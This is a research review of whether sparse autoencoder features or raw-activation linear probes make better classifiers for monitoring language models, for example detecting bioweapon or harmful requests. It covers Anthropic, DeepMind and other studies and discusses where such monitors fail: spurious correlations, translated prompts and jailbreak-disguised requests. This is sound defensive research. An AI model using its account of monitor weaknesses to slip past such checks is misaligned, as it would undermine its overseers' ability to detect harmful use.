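# Do sparse autoencoder features make better classifiers than linear probes?

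## What is being compared, and why might features win?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. For example, it might predict whether a user wants help with a weapon, or whether the model's own answer is dishonest. Probes used as monitors need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

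A classifier's input can be the model's raw activations or the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of more recognisable "features". It is less clear which input is better. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2024) reported that features were competitive with raw activations at detecting prompts about bioweapons, and sometimes better. Researchers have been testing that result since.

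### The two classifiers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector h for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long. These are the raw activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b₀

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Training usually uses logistic regression, which finds the w and b₀ that make the training labels most likely, with some penalty on large weights. The language model does not change. Geometrically, the probe picks one direction in activation space and measures how far h lies along it.

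The SAE is a response to an awkward fact about that space, which is that its individual coordinates rarely mean anything tidy. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap, and it gets away with this because only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder computes

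f = ReLU(Wh + c)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and f usually has many more entries than h. Each entry is a feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations as Df + b, where each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖h − (Df + b)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets their relative weight. Training uses no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs that impose sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a feature counts as active.

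In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error.

An SAE probe is a classifier that reads f instead of h, though rarely all of f. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute the difference between each feature's average on the positive training examples and its average on the negative ones, keep the k features with the largest absolute differences, and fit a logistic regression to those. This selection rule is crude because it ignores scale. A feature that averages 50 on positives and 45 on negatives outranks one that averages 1 and 0, even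 if the second separates the classes perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness but still use the rule, with k = 1,024, because correcting for scale had helped only when k was below 32.

Most of the studies compare classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold, but a classifier with a good AUROC can still perform poorly where false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues'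 attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

### What each classifier can express

Consider a linear probe that reads the SAE's reconstruction in place of h. Leaving out the constant b₀, its score is

w·(Df + b) = (Dᵀw)·f + w·b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the features. Feature i gets a weight equal to the dot product of w with that feature's direction, and w·b is another constant. So a linear classifier on the full set of features can do anything a linear probe on the reconstruction can do. Since h is the reconstruction plus an error e, the ordinary probe's score differs from the feature probe's score by exactly w·e. An SAE probe that can use every feature therefore loses only the information in the reconstruction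 error.

The SAE's reconstruction could lose almost none or almost all of the information about a concept, and you can't tell which from the size of the error. Training mainly rewards an SAE for reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most. If a concept moves h along a direction that carries 1% of the variance, an SAE could drop the concept completely and still explain 99%. The direct check is to train one probe on h and another on the reconstruction and compare them, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did at Google DeepMind. A sparse SAE probe also loses the information in the features it leaves out. If the label depends on 300 features, a probe restricted to 16 can only approximate it.

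An SAE probe can also represent boundaries that no linear probe on h can. There are more features than coordinates, so most weightings of the features do not have the form Dᵀw, and the ReLU makes f a non-linear function of h.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters a good deal under superposition, because a model may build h by adding up concept directions even when no linear function of h can recover a given concept. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, the paper estimates that non-linear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors and concern the recovery of all the concepts, while a probe needs only one. The paper also reports simulations with known concepts, tested on combinations that never occurred together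 in training. Given the true dictionary and a slow optimisation for each input, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, and no more than 500 concepts, it was 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. So a good enough dictionary could beat a linear probe, at least in simulation. But SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, largely because the SAEs had learned directions that were substantially wrong.

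### The case for features

The most precise argument is that features could let a classifier learn from less data. If "asks for help with a dangerous pathogen" really is a combination of five features, a learner that looks for combinations of a few features has far fewer possibilities to search than one that must find an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The choice of penalty affects how many inputs a linear classifier uses. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, drives most weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them in use. In 2004, Andrew Ng studied the case where only one of d inputs is relevant. According to *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012), he found that the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of d under L1, but with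 d itself under L2.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for logistic regression. An algorithm is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test data together leaves its predictions unchanged. Plain gradient descent on the logistic loss has this property, so it cannot favour solutions that line up with the axes. When only s of the d inputs matter and there are n examples, its excess loss over the best possible classifier is at least of order d/n, while a method biased towards sparse solutions achieves order (s log d)/n. The numerator is 4,096 for gradient descent on 4,096 raw coordinates, and about 49 for a sparse method on 16,384 features of which five are relevant.

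That ratio overstates the advantage of features. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and Gaussian, which SAE features are not, and that a handful of inputs is enough, which is the point in dispute. Training the SAE also takes an enormous amount of unlabelled data. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 8 billion activation vectors for a one-layer model. The hope is that the structure the SAE finds in this data will fit labels that arrive later.

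A second argument concerns spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the concept. If every harmful example in a training set happens to end in a bracket, a probe can score well by detecting brackets, even on a test set from the same source. Smith and colleagues point out that more data averages out ordinary noise but not a spurious correlation. They had expected "harmful intent" to break down into a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each represented by one feature or a small cluster. A sparse probe would use those features and few others, while a dense probe, with thousands of free weights, could also fit weak formatting patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar hypothesis and expected the advantage of features to be clearest where labels were few, unbalanced or wrong.

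Probes built on features are also easier to interpret. An engineer can list the features with the largest weights, look at the texts that activate each one, and object to any that are irrelevant. The difference is one of degree, because an engineer can also inspect a raw probe by running it over a large body of text and looking at what it scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues note that this yields a single coarse direction, whereas an SAE probe can be broken down into separate features with separate weights.

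### The case against

A linear probe is trained with labels, whereas an SAE is trained without them and learns whatever features help reconstruct activations in general. The distinction a monitor needs may be only a small part of that. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on all 256 dimensions of the model's representation predicted one kind of error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the validation criteria for the same task. A classifier on many features would have been a fairer comparison, but the result shows that a concept can be easy to predict without having its own SAE feature.

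Even when an SAE has a feature for a concept, that feature may be unreliable. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common defects. In splitting, the SAE spreads one concept over several features. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one. For example, an insect feature might not activate on "mosquito" because a mosquito feature already covers it, and a classifier that kept only the insect feature would miss the mosquitoes. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the information is absent. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three out of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in a synthetic test but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

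The argument about spurious correlations also has a flaw, which Smith and colleagues identified after their own experiments. An SAE could have a clean feature for closing brackets, and sparsity does not favor a feature for violence over that one when a probe selects its features. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that harmful intent is a simple function of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever wrote the labels.

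### From many tokens to one score

So far we have considered a single vector h, but a prompt has one such vector for each token, and the classifier has to make one prediction for the whole prompt. The simplest choice is a last-token probe, which reads only the final token's vector. That vector carries information about earlier tokens because the model mixes context into it, but that information is compressed and filtered. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), pooling over the whole sequence recovers signal "that no single position retains".

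Max-pooling is one way to use the whole text. It keeps the highest value of each feature, or each raw coordinate, over all the tokens. With raw coordinates, this can badly distort the score. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and a probe has weights (1, 1). Each token scores 2, but max-pooling produces (3, 3), which scores 6, although neither token had activations close to (3, 3). Averaging avoids this problem. The mean is (1, 1), which scores 2, because a linear score of the average equals the average of the scores. Scoring every token and then keeping the highest score also gives 2. This is what McKenzie and colleagues mean by taking the maximum, which differs from max-pooling the coordinates.

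Max-pooling raw activations fails in the example because the concept is the sum of the two coordinates, and neither coordinate means anything alone. An SAE feature equal to ReLU(x + y) would be 2 on both tokens, so its maximum would correctly be 2. When the SAE has worked, a feature is zero unless its concept is present, so its maximum measures how strongly the concept appeared at its strongest point in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues note that raw activations are unlikely to have privileged dimensions of this kind. A raw coordinate can also carry information by being very negative, and taking the maximum discards that information. Max-pooling both inputs therefore puts raw activations at a disadvantage, even though it treats both the same way.

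Using features does not solve every problem with the method. A text that mentions a virus in one paragraph and a garden sprayer in another activates the same two features as a plan to spray a virus, and many features will be active somewhere in a long text.

An attention probe uses two vectors, q and v, and learns which tokens to weight. For a token with activation h, the dot product q·h measures the token's relevance. A softmax turns these relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the probe returns the weighted average of v·h. If two tokens have relevance scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Because the result is an average, it can never exceed the highest v·h of any token, so the phantom 6 cannot occur. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the single-headed form, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with several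 pairs of q and v in parallel.

The attention probe did best overall on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, though only slightly better than plain averaging, and the last-token probe did consistently poorly. However, the attention probe's extra vector has to be learned from the training data, and averaging did better when they reduced the training set.

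## What did Anthropic find in October 2024?

Bricken and colleagues tested one task, telling harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They published the results as an informal note and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. SAE features had an advantage over raw activations on synthetic test prompts, and a larger one when those prompts were in other languages. The method that produced this advantage had no advantage on the one test set labelled "human".

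The motive was partly practical. Developers already use fine-tuning and system prompts to keep a model from giving dangerous answers. If a classifier on the model's activations fails on different inputs than those methods do, developers could use it alongside them. The researchers also wanted to know whether the interpretability of features would provide an additional benefit, since many of the predicted benefits of features had not yet appeared.

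### The experiment

The comparison used a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3 Sonnet, the latter with an SAE of one million features. The small model also appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2024), a collection of short research reports. For both models, the classifiers took their input from the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to.

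Both classifiers were logistic regressions. The one trained on features used an L1 penalty, and the one trained on raw activations used an L2 penalty. The researchers tried each with only the last token and with max-pooling over the whole prompt.

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several more synthetic sets, numbered from synthetic_1 upwards, and the "human" set. They chose the strength of the penalties using held-out prompts from synthetic_1, which came from the same distribution as the training data. The Sonnet run had no synthetic_1, so they used synthetic_2 instead. The Sonnet scores on synthetic_2 therefore come from data already used to tune both classifiers.

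On the small model, max-pooled features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets, but reading the last token beat max-pooling on the "human" set. On Sonnet, max-pooled features again did best on the synthetic sets, while raw activations were slightly ahead on the "human" set. The results for the two models agree fairly well, although they come from the same task and the same family of test data. Kantamneni and colleagues, who had no access to the data, note that this may be one of the minority of datasets on which features do better.

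### Two kinds of unfamiliar prompt

Features outperformed raw activations most clearly on synthetic_3. Bricken and colleagues made this set by converting the prompts of synthetic_2 into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. Features reached an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90, so the feature classifier misordered about 4% of pairs of positive and negative examples and the raw classifier about 10%. The gap was wider than on synthetic_2.

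In one example, the raw classifier labelled a question about the long-term complications of pneumonia differently depending on whether it was written in ordinary English or text-message shorthand. The feature classifier correctly labelled the shorthand version harmless. The researchers took all this as evidence that feature classifiers may generalise better to new input formats.

Features did better on translated prompts, but their advantage disappeared on the "human" set, where the prompts came from a different source. Translation changes a prompt's form but keeps its content, while a change of source can also alter the content and remove any patterns left by whatever generated the synthetic prompts.

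Later papers have cited the note for opposite conclusions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), an OpenAI paper that reproduced the benefit of max-pooling features, lists the note among studies in which SAE-based methods generalised worse than the alternatives. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that features can generalise well to other languages in some settings. Each summary fits one of the two tests. Heindrich and colleagues also consider bioweapon classification a "mostly lexical" task. If certain words nearly settle the label, a feature that responds to the same word in several languages will help a classifier a great deal, but it might not help with a more abstract concept.

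### A shortcut in the training data

Bricken and colleagues also examined the features that most influenced the classifier and the prompts that activated them. One feature had a large negative weight, so it pushed the classifier towards "harmless". It responded to instructions about formatting academic publications, which have no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

The researchers then found that this feature was active in 10–15% of prompts in the test sets synthetic_1, synthetic_2 and synthetic_3, and that a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had learned a pattern that held in its training data but did not help it recognise dangerous requests in general.

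To see how much the shortcut mattered, they set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance got worse on the synthetic sets except synthetic_4 and synthetic_5, and stayed about the same on the "human" set. This suggests the shortcut had been raising scores on some of the synthetic sets, so a good score on those sets is weaker evidence than it appears that the classifier learned the concept.

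This also complicates the translation result. Since synthetic_3 is a converted copy of synthetic_2, it has the same link between formatting and harmlessness, and the formatting feature was active there too. Some of the 0.96 may come from a shortcut that still works after translation. The raw classifier trained on the same flawed data, so the comparison is still informative, but it may partly measure which classifier better recognises academic formatting in Korean.

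Prompts that exploited the correlation misled both the classifier on raw activations and the one on features. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped sparse classifiers would ignore spurious correlations. The features did make the correlation easy to find, because they came with readable examples of academic formatting, which an ordinary probe's weights on raw coordinates would not have.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data on harmful intent. One of the best features for separating their two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They doubt that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Bricken and colleagues thought the next best tool would probably be individual neurons, which are harder to interpret. Raw probes may be more useful for finding such flaws than these views suggest. Kantamneni and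 colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest-scoring tokens revealed a punctuation flaw that they had first found through an SAE feature.

### Three choices that mattered

How well features performed depended partly on the Human/Assistant tags, which mark who is speaking in a chat. Bricken and colleagues found that the language model's training data, the SAE's training data and the classifier's prompts should either all have the tags or all lack them. Adding the tags to the classifier's prompts improved the features' performance.

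A plausible reason is that a chat model computes somewhat different activations for text without the tags, and an SAE can only learn features for activations it was trained on. Heindrich and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a sign that SAE classifiers are brittle. Consistent tags mattered for raw activations too, but a raw probe involves only two bodies of text, so there are fewer chances for the tags to be inconsistent.

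The SAE's training data also needed extra biology text. In the September report, Anthropic researchers reported that even their largest Sonnet SAE, with 34 million features, had few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones were about materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After they added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training mix, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens. In the October experiments, the extra biology text improved the feature classifier on every test set except the "human" one. The 0.96 on synthetic_3 came from an SAE whose training mix was 90% biology.

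Oversampling weakens the case that an SAE trained without labels will suit later tasks, because the researchers knew the task in advance and chose the training data to suit it. They argue that some tailoring may be unavoidable, because learning every feature in a layer might take more computation than today's pre-training runs use. The SAE may also have partly learned the style of synthetic bioweapons text, which would explain why oversampling did not improve results on the "human" set, but the note has no experiment that isolates this.

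Max-pooling allowed features to beat raw activations on every synthetic set, rather than just match them. Smith and colleagues saw only a small benefit from max-pooling on their task. They guess that the model had already gathered the information about harmful intent into the token that ends the user's turn, which left less to collect from the rest of the prompt.

Bricken and colleagues were not sure why max-pooling did worse on the "human" set. They point out that it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as reading only the last token does. If 300 features are active on one token, roughly 30,000 are active across the prompt, and some of those will match the synthetic labels for bad reasons. The L1 penalty discards most of the features, but it may keep a formatting feature that predicts the labels well. Reading only the last token gives the classifier fewer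 such shortcuts.

The baseline is also a problem. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the note also uses max-pooling for raw activations, where it works poorly. The other raw-activation classifier used only the last token and so missed much of the prompt. Neither is a strong way to use raw activations across a long text, so the synthetic results can't separate the value of the features from the value of a pooling method that suits them.

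### Decision trees

Bricken and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which classifies a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one of the classifier's inputs. They chose a depth of five using the synthetic_1 validation prompts. Such a tree applies at most five tests to any one prompt and contains at most 31 in total.

The trees did worse than logistic regression. Among the trees, those trained on features beat those trained on raw activations. This is to be expected, because each question in a tree compares one input with a threshold. If a concept corresponds to a single feature, one question is enough to detect it. If it is a direction spread over thousands of raw coordinates, the tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with cuts along single coordinates, and 31 cuts are too few to do this well in thousands of dimensions. The result supports the view that individual features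 are more meaningful than individual raw coordinates. It provides little evidence about which input is better for a linear classifier, which can combine all the coordinates at once.

The trees are appealing because a person can read them. The researchers show a simplified tree with only three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, turning a substance into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. Its thresholds are close to zero, so each step in effect checks whether a feature was active at all. The researchers suggest that such a tree may be a good choice when interpretability matters more than performance.

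### Information in the reconstruction error

Where features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by adding back the reconstruction error, which they call the residual. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on this error and used its predicted probability as an extra input to the feature classifier. In a Sonnet run that used only the last token, the combined classifier performed as well as one trained on raw activations.

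Classifiers that used only the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, did about as well as those that used the features or the raw activations. This is surprising because one might have expected the error to be mostly noise.

The researchers guess that the cause is shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty that keeps SAE features sparse. Take the simplest case, in which an activation consists of one feature direction of length 1, present with strength x. The SAE chooses a feature value f to minimise

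(x − f)² + λf

The best choice is f = x − λ/2, as long as x is large enough. With λ = 2, the SAE outputs 9 when x = 10 and 4 when x = 5, leaving 1 in the reconstruction error both times. So whenever the feature is active, a small component along its direction stays in the error. A linear classifier can compensate with a larger weight, provided that the rest of the error doesn't obscure the signal.

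On this account, the features and the error contain much of the same information, so a good score from the error classifier does not show that the features missed anything. Alternatively, the SAE may have left out directions that matter for the task, and the error classifier may have used them. Combining the two inputs improved the results, which suggests that the features did lack some useful information in this run. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further. One check would be to repeat the test with a TopK SAE, which does not need the penalty that causes the shrinkage.

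### The authors' verdict

Bricken and colleagues describe raw activations as a strong baseline and warn that features add significant complexity. They do not recommend replacing linear probes, and they write that raw activations may be the better choice when performance matters more than the particular benefits of features.

The Anthropic researchers also suggested that attention-based pooling might improve classifiers built on either features or raw activations. Reading only the last token and taking the maximum across tokens both discard information, and each applies the same rule to every prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later compared their attention probe on raw activations with max-pooled features.

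## Does the advantage survive stronger baselines and more datasets?

The advantage mostly does not survive. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features on 113 datasets and found no condition in which they raised average performance. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests, and their team at Google DeepMind made basic SAE research a lower priority. The two studies share two authors, and both rely mainly on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and its public SAEs.

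### A test on 113 datasets

The datasets are yes-or-no tasks that vary widely in difficulty. In some, the classifier must decide whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a text contains a certain phrase. In others, it must decide whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They took features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, using SAEs of three sizes, from about 16,000 to 1 million features. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on 16 or 128 features.

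They gave the raw activations five methods:

- logistic regression
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to the directions along which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

Picking the best of many methods by test score tends to overstate its performance. If ten probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test measures each with an independent standard error of 0.02, the best of the ten will appear to score about 0.83. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data held out from training, as a practitioner could, and only then looked at its test score. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test AUROC measures how much adding SAE probes would help that practitioner.

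With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers expected this because an SAE discards information, and its structure can add little when the training set is large and clean. They then made the training data worse by cutting the number of examples to as few as two, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. Because flipping labels also corrupts the validation data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in that test. SAE features brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. The same tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of SAE, also showed no meaningful average gain, although features did well on a few more individual datasets.

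The selection procedure slightly disadvantages SAE probes. Including several of them raises the chance of picking one that did well on validation by luck. When examples were very scarce, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. But SAE probes also lost on average in direct comparisons with the baselines, so the selection procedure does not explain the result.

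It is less clear what happens when only one class is scarce, as when a monitor for rare misbehaviour might have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that earlier studies either shrank both classes together or went no lower than 5% positives. Their own experiments, with as few as one spam email against 1,750 ordinary ones, mainly test whether training on all the negatives helps (it usually did) and do not settle which input is better.

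### Why the authors changed their minds

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first described this work in a post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* The post covered just over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. When 30% of the training labels were flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher flip rates they won on more than 60%. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that a probe limited to a few meaningful features can't easily fit wrong labels.

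Wins like these are useful only if someone can predict where they will occur. Kantamneni and Engels later explained that they had been taking the best test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better method, so they concluded that their successes on noisy data had probably been luck. Win rates also don't measure the size of the wins and losses. Features had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. At the noisiest extreme, half of the labels are flipped at random, so the labels carry no information and a win there is not evidence that features work better.

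They had also been optimistic because max-pooling brought gains and SAE features revealed faults in datasets. Both results looked less impressive once they tried harder to match them with raw activations.

### The "living room" feature

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. They trained probes on eight ordinary datasets and tested them on 300 altered examples of each. They translated three of the datasets and changed the names in three others, for example by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. For the remaining two, they used published versions designed to be harder.

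One translated task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. The researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The SAE had apparently learned the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed the problem to Gemma Scope's mostly English training data. They had also seen it with a "control group" feature, which did not respond to the Spanish, German or French translations.

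This looks like the opposite of Bricken and colleagues' result, in which features had their clearest advantage on translated prompts. Both results can be true, because the SAEs were trained on different text and the tasks differ. A bioweapons classifier can use many features, so it may still work if one fails.

Irrelevant features could also have caused the drop. To test this, the researchers took the eight most important features for each of three tasks, then had one language model describe them and another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. Removing the low-ranked features raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, but that feature scored highest of the eight on the French text, at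 0.65.

### Reading the whole text

All of these probes read only the last token, whereas Anthropic's best results on synthetic data came from max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooled features on a random subset of the datasets, which raised the SAE probes' win rate over last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added an attention probe on raw activations and used validation scores to choose between last-token and pooled versions for both SAE features and raw activations. The SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%.

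Much of the apparent gain came from comparing SAE probes that read the whole text with raw probes that read a single token. On a hate-speech dataset, the last-token raw probe scored 0.72, the best pooled SAE probe 0.79 and the attention probe 0.81. On tweets expressing happiness, the SAE features stayed slightly ahead, 0.853 to 0.851. Reducing each pooled feature to a yes or no, as another group had recommended, made the SAE probes worse.

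These percentages rest on few datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of datasets in the paper's detailed results, although its text mentions 60. On 21 of those 46, the ordinary last-token probe already scored at least 0.99, so nothing could beat it by much. The comparison shows that a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage, but not that weak baselines explain every disagreement between papers. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that showing this would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier. The attention probe is also not always the strongest baseline, since Tyagi and Heimersheim found that its AUROC was lower when it trained on a few positives and a great many negatives.

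Newer SAEs have not performed much better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a newer design that beat older SAEs on a separate benchmark, SAEBench, at every setting tried, but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

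### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested how well classifiers generalise to unfamiliar prompts, where they thought features might have an advantage. The classifier had to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model complied. The 4,046 training examples combined a standard set of harmful requests with a set of harmless instructions, and the 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources. The researchers also disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and placed other harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

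The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. No single feature could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features could fit it and were nearly perfect on new examples from the same source. Out of distribution, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe, although the researchers had predicted they would do better.

They suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs did worse because they had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, whereas extra biology text had helped on most of Anthropic's test sets.

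To check whether the sparse probes used too few features, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 AUROC below probes on raw activations. On out-of-distribution prompts, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. On those prompts, the raw probe misordered about one pair in a thousand, while the reconstruction probes misordered 40 to 50.

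Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. Alternatively, because many directions can separate an easy training set, the probe trained on reconstructions may have learned one that generalises worse. Training a probe on reconstructions of some out-of-distribution prompts and testing it on others would help distinguish these explanations.

A bigger limitation is that features could at best tie with a baseline at 0.999, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks on which linear probes perform poorly. Before the comparison, the researchers had also used features to find and remove spurious correlations from the data. They presume that the linear probe would otherwise have learned those correlations and generalised less well. If so, the features improved the baseline they were compared with. Still, features could have come close to 0.999, and they mostly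 fell clearly short.

After these results the team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research, at least for the time being, and to work instead on problems such as how models change between versions and how reasoning models work. The probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision. The team also cited other groups' negative results on steering models and on removing knowledge from them, along with known defects of SAEs. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models, and it did not claim that everyone should stop working on them. It also did not confidently extend its findings to all out-of-distribution settings.

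### Finding faults in datasets

Both groups had more success using features to inspect their data. Smith and colleagues' question-mark feature revealed that only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset that mixes human writing with text by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

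The benchmark has other faults of this kind. One feature separated three news-topic datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length. Raw probes can exploit such cues too, which may be one reason so many scores are close to 1.0.

In CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature responded to ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it contradicted the label looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by people. The 25% may be an overestimate, because Kantamneni and Engels reported in the first post that the models' verdicts depended on the prompt, which asked about punctuation as well as grammar.

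The single feature, a probe on 128 features and a raw probe had about the same accuracy at judging grammar when scored against the majority votes. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature did best and the raw probe worst, which makes sense because one feature has little capacity to learn labelling errors. But if overall accuracy was equal, the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

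Simple probes found the same faults. Among the sentences labeled grammatical, those that a raw probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn." But the researchers already knew from a feature what to look for, as they had with the punctuation fault. Kantamneni and Engels write that features made the work considerably easier, because public tools already show which texts activate each one. They also expect the raw-probe method to miss a spurious pattern that is only the classifier's second or third most important. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model being monitored. A team could inspect its data with features from a smaller model, then train the probe on a larger one.

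### Do these experiments test SAEs at all?

In a public exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human-understandable concepts, with nothing missing, sparse probes on its features might generalise no better than ordinary probes. Marks had already thought the arguments for a benefit from using a few sensible concepts were fairly weak. If there is no such benefit, he said, people should lower their expectations of interpretability more generally.

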